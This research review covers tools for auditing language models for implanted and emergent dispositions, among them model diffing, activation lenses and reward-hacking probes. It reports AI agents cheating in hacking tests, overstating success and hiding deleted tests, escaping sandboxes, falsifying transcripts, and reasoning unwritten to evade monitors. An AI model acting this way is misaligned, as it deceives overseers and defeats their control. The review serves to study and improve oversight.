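Two models can show the same disposition equally often and still produce very different results with a white-box tool, because training changed their internals differently. These differences affect black-box probing less. A finding such as "the logit lens detects a food preference" may therefore hold for only some ways of training in that preference.

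How widely a disposition is spread matters for similar reasons, but researchers use the word "distributed" in several senses.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

A disposition can be spread across a model's weights. Fine-tuning may change millions of them, and the changes may follow one simple pattern or many unrelated ones.

It can also be distributed across internal features and layers, so that no single direction in the activations carries most of it.

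Finally, a disposition can be distributed across situations. Constant flattery is widely distributed in this sense, unlike a habit that needs a rare trigger.

A disposition can be widespread in one of these senses and narrow in another. Training might change the weights of the travel assistant from the earlier example in every layer, yet the assistant might favour its airline only on business trips and through a single direction in its activations. The internal trace can also appear in more situations than the behaviour does. While the assistant reads a text about gardening, its activations might shift slightly towards air travel, although its reply would never mention an airline.

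### A readable mark on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for a trace of this kind in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played Taboo, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

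The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results:

δⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ [h_tuned,ⱼ(xₙ) − h_original,ⱼ(xₙ)]

Here xₙ is a text, j is the token's position and N is 10,000. Averaging mostly removes differences specific to one text and leaves a shift that the fine-tuned model applies to almost any text.

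The researchers used the logit lens and Patchscope to translate the shift into words. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat words, and the model then tends to write a word that matches the vector. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope words were related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of model.

The team also steered each fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered 20 everyday requests. When the request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about a cosy cat coffee, the model trained on risky financial advice offered to triple the reader's risk, and a model with false beliefs about cakes began describing a baking method. The steered text resembled the fine-tuning data, which the auditor did not need to see.

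An investigator agent running on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. The table shows the percentage of models for which it succeeded.

| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send | Broad subject or purpose | Most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and steered replies | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Words and steered replies | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

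Each prompt went to both the fine-tuned model and the original, so the black-box agent could compare them too. This is strong evidence of a white-box advantage over plain chat. However, an agent could pass the broad test by naming cake baking without identifying a single false fact. The black-box agent also lacked the scaffolded tools that did best in AuditBench. It did very well on the Taboo models, whose replies openly state that they are playing the game.

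Minder and colleagues explain the mark as overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by favouring cake-related text in every context. It doesn't have to learn when cakes are relevant, because the training data includes nothing else.

To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

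h′ = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only the component along δ, and I is the identity matrix. After the replacement, all three tested models predicted their fine-tuning documents worse. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a small Gemma model, predicted web text slightly worse, but replacing components along random activation differences had a similar effect on it.

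In these models, a single direction at one layer carried much of the readable information, but it was present in far more situations than the behaviour. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. The trace from narrow training was also strong enough to be detectable with a less exact comparison. On five false facts in two base models, the agent did about as well when the reference was the base model from before any chat training.

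### Reading the change in the weights

An auditor with both versions can also skip the activations and analyse the weight difference ΔW directly. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is an input pattern, u is the direction the matrix adds to its output in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first accounts for σ₁² / Σσᵢ² of the total change. That share is 98 per cent if the strengths are 10, 1 and 1, but 1 per cent if there are 100 equal strengths.

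The rank truncation method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference. If the implanted behaviour dominates the change, truncation preserves most of it and removes weaker side effects of training. The method works on document-trained AuditBench models, which suggests that their behaviours are concentrated in the strongest part of the change. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found these models easier to audit. The method does poorly on transcript-trained models, which may be because their behaviours are more spread out, or because the strongest part of the change reflects something else, such as the style of the transcripts.

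Some of this concentration can come from the training technique. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by training a small add-on instead of the full weight matrices. At rank 16, ΔW can have at most 16 non-zero parts, whatever the model learns.

A weight difference can also look distributed even when the behaviour is simple. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the example of reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The model's outputs stay the same, but the weight difference ΔW becomes large in every direction, which can hide the effect of fine-tuning. An attacker could do this, though ordinary training wouldn't.

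In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a model as it runs by checking how closely its activations align with the strongest directions. On one set of five backdoored models, this caught every triggered prompt. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, detection remained perfect for two models but was no better than chance for another. The method therefore depends heavily on having the original model. It also detects a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger.

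Kane and colleagues' limited-parameter fine-tuning also concerns the weights, but it trains a randomly chosen 3 to 25 per cent of them, so it doesn't show where a behaviour is stored or how concentrated it is. If the share is too large, a clean model learns the behaviour just as well as one that already had it, and the method can't distinguish the two.

### Comparing outputs instead

Adversarial decoding, the black-box method in the same model-diffing paper, compares the scores that two models give to each possible next word. A simple formula for this kind of comparison is

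s(t) = ℓ(t) + β[ℓ(t) − ℓ_ref(t)]

where ℓ(t) is the fine-tuned model's score for word t, ℓ_ref(t) is the reference model's, and β sets how much to amplify the difference. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives one word a probability of 0.1 per cent and the reference gives it 0.01 per cent, while both give another word 30 per cent. In the fine-tuned model, the first word is 300 times less likely than the second. With β set to 2, it is only three times less likely, so it will probably appear in a few samples.

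Adversarial decoding did as well as rank truncation on AuditBench. Hidden dispositions in document-trained models may therefore be easy to find from the weights and also not hard to find from outside, if the auditor can see word probabilities. Many providers reveal few or none of these.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs only the models' replies. They gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed. They then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The competing method passed the replies through a separate reader model and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

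The two methods were about equally accurate and their findings about equally interesting, and the language model gave more general descriptions. But both are black-box methods, because the autoencoder reads the activations of the reader model, not those of the models being compared. The result therefore doesn't show how well black-box comparison competes with white-box diffing.

Both methods detected one behaviour that appeared in few situations. The model had been trained on risky financial advice, and the language model's description of the harmful advice applied to only 3.4 per cent of 500 test prompts. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were also shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

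Neither method revealed that another model assumed every user was a woman. The replies never stated the assumption, and few of the prompts could have elicited it. Auditors who knew to ask about gender had easily found the same kind of assumption by prefilling, but Kempf and colleagues were testing whether the difference would emerge from everyday requests.

### The Model Organism Lottery

The studies so far compare models that differ in several ways at once. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour and its expression rate as constant as they could and varied the training. Their 61 models come from two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and have one of three quirks:

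- **Cake baking.** The model believes eight false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. It expresses them in about 30 per cent of answers to relevant prompts.
- **Italian food.** The model prefers Italian dishes when a conversation turns to food, and shows this in about 12 per cent of relevant answers.
- **Submarines.** The model brings up submarines in about 77 per cent of answers on military subjects.

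The researchers implanted each quirk by transcript distillation, synthetic document fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh recipe, integrated DPO, was meant to be closer to how a real model might acquire a quirk. For this, they repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo's original development after changing or adding examples that made up less than 2.5 per cent of the data. The model therefore learned the quirk during its normal training instead of in an extra stage at the end.

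They also trained 96 students by distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to prevent the kind of hidden transfer in which a model can pick up a preference for cats from another model's number sequences.

The main comparison applied four white-box tools to differences between a trained model and its original: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens adjusts the logit lens for changes that later layers normally make. It computes W·J·h instead of W·h, where J is the average effect of a small change at the current layer on the final layer.

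In the activation oracle test, the models read 20 prompts unrelated to their quirks. The oracle described the activation differences, and another language model guessed the quirk from those descriptions. The table gives the average success rates.

| Models | Success rate with activation oracles, per cent |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1 |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8 |
| All students of trained models | 16.3 |
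| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9 |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7 |
| Students of DPO models | 5.6 |

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score for both oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. There was one exception with the logit lens, for Italian food, but it is weak because the integrated model's best score came from a middle layer, where the researchers found almost no logit-lens results above the noise level.

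The ranking of the remaining recipes was much less consistent, changing with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Training the submarine models on examples that a language model had written from scratch, rather than on adapted existing examples, generally made the quirk harder to read, even when the models expressed it about as often. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, although the team tested this only for cake baking.

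A sparse autoencoder did even worse. On unrelated prompts, only one of the 12 Gemma models tested had more quirk-related features than the noise level, and it barely did. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models were above the noise level, so the autoencoder could help an auditor who already suspected the right subject.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the extra training data may have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the activations. A student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may not inherit that signature. This explanation would also fit the low scores for students of DPO models. The preference data consisted of pairs of answers that differed only in the quirk, and DPO trains on the contrast between them, so a model is less likely to learn a style that both answers share.

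These results do not show that black-box probing would have done better. The researchers deliberately kept the quirks hard to spot by simply reading the models' answers. To check this, an investigator that did not know about the quirks read each model's normal answers to 20 unrelated requests, and for most models it found almost nothing. The researchers excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main results because their quirk was too easy to spot from these answers.

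However, the investigator could not ask its own questions. The original OLMo model mentions submarines in 21 per cent of answers to military prompts, so an auditor who asked each version ten such questions would see about two mentions from the original and eight from a typical submarine model. The food preference is harder to find because it raises the rate of Italian recommendations only from 3 to about 12 per cent. An auditor would need roughly 130 food questions per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. In both cases, the auditor would also have to think to ask about the subject.

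### Does unrelated training data remove the mark?

If the mark comes from overfitting to one subject, adding other subjects to the training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues confirmed this with false-fact models by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even the smallest addition substantially weakened the mark. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject.

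Szablewski and colleagues found no such consistent effect when they mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit-lens scores tended to fall, but many were too close to the noise level to count as evidence.

The two studies controlled for different things. Minder and colleagues held the number of false-fact documents constant as they added web text. In one Llama model the belief became weaker as they did so, and some of the loss in readability may have come from this weaker disposition. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the quirk was equally strong with and without unrelated data. Document training for the Italian food quirk in OLMo used 224 examples without unrelated data. With unrelated data, it used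 1,152 examples, half of them about the quirk, and twice the learning rate. This heavier training may have restored part of the mark that mixing would otherwise have removed.

The amount of training also differed. The OLMo cake models trained on documents saw at most 1,440 examples, so they had less chance to overfit than models trained on 40,000 documents. The unrelated chat data that Szablewski and colleagues used for their transcript and DPO models also contained many duplicates, so it was less varied than they intended.

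Wang and colleagues, who retrained the Pando models, applied Patchscope to 19 of the OLMo models from the Lottery. For the two cake models trained on documents, about a quarter of the words it produced were related to the quirk, with a slightly higher share for the one whose training included unrelated data. For the other 17 models, the share was at most 5.5 per cent, although most of them had also been narrowly fine-tuned. The mark on unrelated text therefore depends on more than how narrow the training subject is, and synthetic documents seem particularly likely to leave it.

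Mixing can also add a new detectable pattern to the outputs. When Wang and colleagues added chat data to the training of other models, bullet lists appeared in 11.1 per cent of the resulting models' reasoning on maths problems, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original. A black-box auditor could notice the lists, but they would reveal the style of the added data, not the implanted behaviour.

### Are models closer to the original easier to read?

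The Lottery results suggest that more natural training makes a quirk harder to read. Wang and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Among the same 19 models, the quirk was easier to read with the logit lens in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and style of reasoning (0.58).

These correlations hold only when the lens is applied to the fine-tuned model alone. Applying it to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models gave no significant correlation, and activation oracles gave none in either setting. The Lottery's main results all use differences between the two models.

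The OLMo submarine models illustrate how both findings can be true. The table uses measurements from Szablewski and colleagues to give the probability, in percent, that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related words at its best layer.

| Training | Expression rate | Lens on the difference | Lens on the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 3.4 | 0.081 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5 | 9.5 | 0.051 |
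| DPO, unmixed | 74.9 | 20.8 | 0.054 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6 | 16.2 | 0.024 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2 | 68.7 | 0.024 |

The integrated model scores lowest on the difference and highest on its own. The unmixed transcript model scores 20 times as high as the integrated model on the difference, although it mentions submarines slightly less often.

A likely reason is that subtracting the original model isolates whatever training changed, so heavy or stylistically odd training produces a strong signal, while reading one model alone has no such advantage. The single-model reading may work better if training has left the model's normal representations intact, because the lens translates activations with vocabulary weights suited to those representations.

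Expression rates can hide these differences because a behaviour may stop getting stronger before the weights stop changing. When Wang and colleagues shrank the weight change in one model by 20 per cent, the behaviour remained about as frequent and the model recovered some of its original abilities. Two models with equal expression rates can therefore have very different amounts of unnecessary weight change, which a diffing tool may detect.

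The finding about single models is less certain than the finding about differences. The numbers in the last column are very small and their margins of error overlap, and Szablewski and colleagues put logit-lens scores of this kind at or below the noise level. Wang and colleagues also saw more relevant words in the better-preserved models in their own measurements, but they had only 19 models. Most of their correlation comes from DPO models scoring higher than the others on both ability and readability, so it could reflect some other effect of DPO.

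### Three biases in medical models

Wang and colleagues also trained models with more realistic dispositions. Each was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to show one of three biases on multiple-choice medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the choice of answer, so the models had not been trained to explain the bias when the researchers later asked for step-by-step reasoning.

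They kept 163 models that showed their bias often enough and mostly behaved normally when the patient's age, race or gender was different. Patchscope revealed almost no trace of the biases on unrelated text. These biases are narrow in that they appear mainly in specific situations, and they lack the widespread internal traces of the false-fact models.

An auditing agent started with ten sample answers and the information that the model might have some clinical bias. It could ask the model up to 15 questions. In some runs it could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder, so the experiment measured what each tool added to black-box access. A judge scored the agent's final description from 1 to 5.

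The race bias was easiest to find by prompting and the age bias hardest. When the models chose the biased answer, their reasoning mentioned the bias 79 per cent of the time for race, 44 per cent for gender and 9 per cent for age. Across all the models, the correlation between this rate and black-box success was 0.79.

The white-box tools helped most with racial bias, which was already the easiest bias to find from outside. All three tools improved the results for it. In one case, the black-box agent reported only that the model gave unsafe advice. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "Asians" and "smaller" on a dosing question, and an agent given those words correctly reported underdosing.

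For age, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points. In one model, steering produced a false statement that a patient was taking lithium. The agent then spent an entire investigation on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested the patient's age.

Medical models that stayed closer to the original model were not consistently easier to read with the Jacobian lens. Among models with the race bias, the lens showed more relevant words for those that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For the gender and age biases, it showed fewer relevant words for models with better chat quality (correlations −0.40 and −0.49).

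Both kinds of method mostly failed to find the age bias, at least with this agent. With black-box access alone, the agent asked an average of 3.4 questions. Even all 15 would have been too few to measure a bias that rarely appears in the model's reasoning. If a model chose aggressive treatment for 60 per cent of young patients and 30 per cent of older ones, an auditor would need about 40 cases from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

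## Do the findings hold for dispositions that nobody implanted?

Researchers planted most of the dispositions discussed so far so that they could check an auditor's report against a known answer. Emergent dispositions, which arise from ordinary training, have no known answer, so if an auditor reports that a commercial model slants its policy advice, nobody can check the report this way.

Model diffing is also much less useful. In a typical model organism, the two versions differ only by narrow training on one subject. The developer of a commercial model may still have the version from before chat training, but comparing the two would show everything that turned the model into an assistant, and a slant in policy advice would be a small part of that difference. The previous release may be no better as a reference. If the developer trained the new model from scratch, the two models' activations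 won't correspond, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

Ordinary training also mixes the tendency with everything else the model learns, so it is less likely to leave the readable mark that narrow fine-tuning leaves. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks were hardest to read when blended into a model's normal preference training.

An auditor can still get a known answer by turning a question about the model into an experiment. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes writing such questions as short programs. To look for sandbagging, the program generates 20 tasks of one kind and has the model do each with and without a line announcing a safety evaluation. A judge rates the replies from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the line, the program reports sandbagging on that kind of task. However, a model that recognises tests without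 being told might do badly in both conditions, and the program would miss the sandbagging.

### Scoring tools on natural behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* uses experiments of this kind to test white-box tools. A model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. A language model reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies for each edit, and measures how the behaviour's rate changes.

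In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma described the range as if max were the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in one of 30 replies. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57 per cent of replies. Removing the surrounding code made hardly any difference. The parameter names thus trigger a stable tendency in Gemma to describe the range they suggest rather than the one the code produces.

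To score a tool, the researchers give a predictor one transcript and one proposed edit, and ask it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. About half of the edits in the test changed the rate by at least 50 points, and the others by no more than 15. One predictor sees only the transcript and the edit. Each of the others can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None may run the edited prompt or steer the model, because that would come close to looking up the answer.

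The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, with three language models as predictors. The measure is again AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
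| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and both autoencoders made Gemini's significantly worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they studied Qwen3-8B, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. With Opus as the predictor, they varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions each call returned. The change from the transcript-only score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Having another model tune each tool's prompts and settings overnight didn't help either.

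This is strong evidence that these three tools add little to a transcript when the task is to explain a known behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how white-box tools compare with black-box probing, because black-box experiments supplied the correct answers. An auditor who can query the model would simply run the edit. A complete investigation costs about two dollars in calls to the investigating model.

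The study also doesn't test whether a tool can discover a rare disposition, because all the behaviours were common and visible, and only their causes were hidden. A behaviour that appeared in one reply in 1,000 would have about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in 30 replies, so the screening would almost never select it. Another limit is that the researchers kept only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause, though the tools did no better without this filter.

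### Why the tools did not improve the predictions

The predictors did use the tools' output. Opus changed its answer on 8 to 16 per cent of the edits, depending on the tool and on whether the edit mattered, but these changes helped and hurt its accuracy about equally. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had little effect and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on those that mattered. Its overall accuracy fell by about two points, because the descriptions mostly pushed it towards predicting no effect.

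Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions moved Opus's estimate in the right direction. When a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. After reading the transcript, Opus estimated a 50 per cent chance that the edit would make a difference. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate to 25 per cent, and the edit made no difference.

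In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, though it had answered correctly from the transcript alone.

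The researchers then searched the descriptions for statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of the edits that mattered and 30 per cent of those that didn't, but they largely repeated what a reader could see in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by 0.001.

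Most of the readouts in Pando also repeated what was in the input. This study did not include the gradient methods that did better there, so their advantage is untested on natural behaviour. Activations may also not contain the causal relationship in a form that any readout could recover.

Dispositions are easier to find with a readout in model organisms because the auditor can look for a concept that doesn't belong. If "gold" is active in a conversation where nobody has mentioned gold, it stands out. But when Gemma misreads a function, the cause is a pair of words in the prompt, so the auditor would see nothing unusual in a readout that contains them.

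The researchers also tried training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Two Qwen models learned to do this about as well as Opus. But when the team trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The training apparently taught facts about behaviour that any model could learn, rather than giving a model special access to its own internals. Earlier work on the same pair of models had found such access in a narrower task, so the question is still open. If the new result is right, self-description may work better for narrowly trained habits, which introspection adapters often recover, than for the many small tendencies of an ordinary model.

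### Unspoken states in production models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to explain several behaviours that nobody had planted. One model answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Another model reported the correct answer to a sum and ignored a calculator's wrong output, because it had already worked out the answer itself. A third kept stating a wrong answer although its reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect label.

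*Would this change your answer?* tests whether an auditor needed the autoencoder to think of these causes. The researchers described each behaviour, and a fourth about planning rhymes in poetry, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses, ten times each. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten, and often it came first. The researchers wrote the descriptions after they knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, the explanations were apparently not hard to come up with. The autoencoder would be more valuable if it could show which of five plausible explanations is correct, but the experiment with Gemma casts doubt on whether it can.

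Awareness of being tested is a harder case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reported signs of it in Claude Opus 4.6 where the model's text did not mention it. Most auditors already worry about this possibility, so they hardly need a tool to suggest it, but they can't confirm it by reading the output. Editing the prompt can help only up to a point. If an auditor makes a scenario look more realistic and the model then behaves worse, the model may have stopped suspecting a test, or the edit may have changed what was at stake. In its safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses white-box tools on questions like this, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results.

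Such a reading indicates a momentary state, in which the model represents one conversation as a test at one point in the text. A developer would worry about a disposition to behave better whenever that state is present, and establishing such a disposition takes many conversations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the scenarios where the readout detects this state and in 10 per cent of the others. An auditor would need about 140 scenarios of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The two groups would also have to be alike in other respects, or the difference might come from the scenarios themselves.

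### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut the developer didn't intend, such as copying the answer key. Reinforcement learning can encourage it without anyone meaning to. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a search for internal signs of it in capable open-weight models. Goodfire started with simple invented code examples and computed a direction in the activations from the difference between group averages, much as researchers build persona vectors.

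To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for the web texts that activated it most. One described manufacturers that design computers to run fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing program that used a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither text resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to track the general idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire then built probes that caught cases language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and the probes worked on material well beyond their training data.

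That is better evidence for white-box tools than the prediction experiment offers, because nobody implanted the behaviour and the probes found instances that another method missed. But an auditor wouldn't have needed probes to discover the tendency. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks. Even at the lowest rate, a random sample of five transcripts would have a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one example. The definition of reward hacking is broad, though, and includes reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a solution from memory, as well as more blatant cheating.

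Probes mainly add the ability to screen very large numbers of transcripts. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, and having a language model review them all would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which activation probes form the first layer of internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent and then further automated investigation before people respond.

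Like a trigger detector, a probe that is reliable on a benchmark where cheating is routine could produce mostly false alarms in everyday use if cheating is rare there. If the probe flags 90 per cent of runs that contain a hack and 5 per cent of honest runs, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct when half of all runs contain a hack, but only about 27 per cent are correct when 2 per cent of runs do.

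A reward-hacking probe also detects a momentary state, but an auditor can count how often that state occurs. If the probe is active in 60 per cent of runs on impossible tasks and 5 per cent of runs on solvable ones, the auditor has learned something about the trigger and the expression rate, and can confirm it by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts. As with any probe, the auditor must think of reward hacking before they can test for it.

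### What behavioural audits have found

Several audits in 2026 found serious problems in recent models without looking at activations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests in which models search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters, under rules that limit which systems they may attack. AISI used a language model to review the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and found that every model tested tried to break the rules in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the test software for the answer.

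Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, which suggests that the rates depend on how each developer trains its models.

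In the same study, questioning the models and reading their reasoning worked much worse on natural behaviour than checking the record of their actions, which exposed the cheating. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, though some may really have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action.

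*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2 per cent of sessions. One agent told the user that it had converted a set of tests, but didn't disclose that it had deleted one it couldn't convert, even though it had noted the deletion in its reasoning. Real sessions have an advantage over invented prompts because users supply the triggers naturally. At a rate of 2 per cent, an auditor who reads 150 random sessions has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case, if they can recognise it.

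A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restricted test environments during a hacking benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

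The incident was not a fair test of either white-box or black-box methods. Henry argues that it shows a need to read activations, which the published reports never mention, but the investigators could not query the main model involved and so had no opportunity to try. OpenAI says its black-box system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running.

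These audits can show that black-box methods find many emergent dispositions, but not what share they find, because a disposition that left no trace in actions or text wouldn't be counted. The falsified transcripts also show that an agent can tamper with the evidence, a problem that didn't arise with AuditBench's chat models.

### The case for more white-box monitoring

Developers and government testers increasingly expect black-box evidence to become less informative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation are likely to change. By December, AISI had test results to compare with that forecast. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some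 faster than expected.

Monitoring usually means having one language model read another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. It works less well if the monitored model can do the important reasoning without writing it down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts.

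The institute also instructed models to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused in 64 per cent of all its test runs. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test measures what a model can do when instructed, so it isn't evidence that the model is disposed to escape.

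Research at OpenAI suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing down their steps as their basic ability to predict text improves. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can help a model control what its written reasoning shows. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but both suggest that monitoring will get harder.

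In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards immediate safety work. The team now wants to inspect activations for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after an incident.

The evidence supports the first of these aims better than the second. A probe can watch for a known kind of misbehaviour, and the reward-hacking results suggest that this works on ordinary models. Finding which part of the context drove a decision is close to the task on which activation oracles and both kinds of autoencoder added nothing. Tools should help more when the transcript explains less, and Pando's upper limit on the gain allows for this. But most of the tests on Gemma and Qwen used models that wrote no reasoning, and the tools still didn't help. Those models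 were also much smaller than the ones that worry AISI, so the results may differ for larger models.

### Which results should carry over?

A rare or triggered behaviour is as hard to find when it arose by accident as when a researcher planted it, so sending many varied prompts should help in both cases. Auditors are also likely to make the same errors in both, fixing on an early idea or mistaking normal behaviour for something sinister. These errors are probably worse with natural dispositions, because nobody can tell the auditor that something is definitely there.

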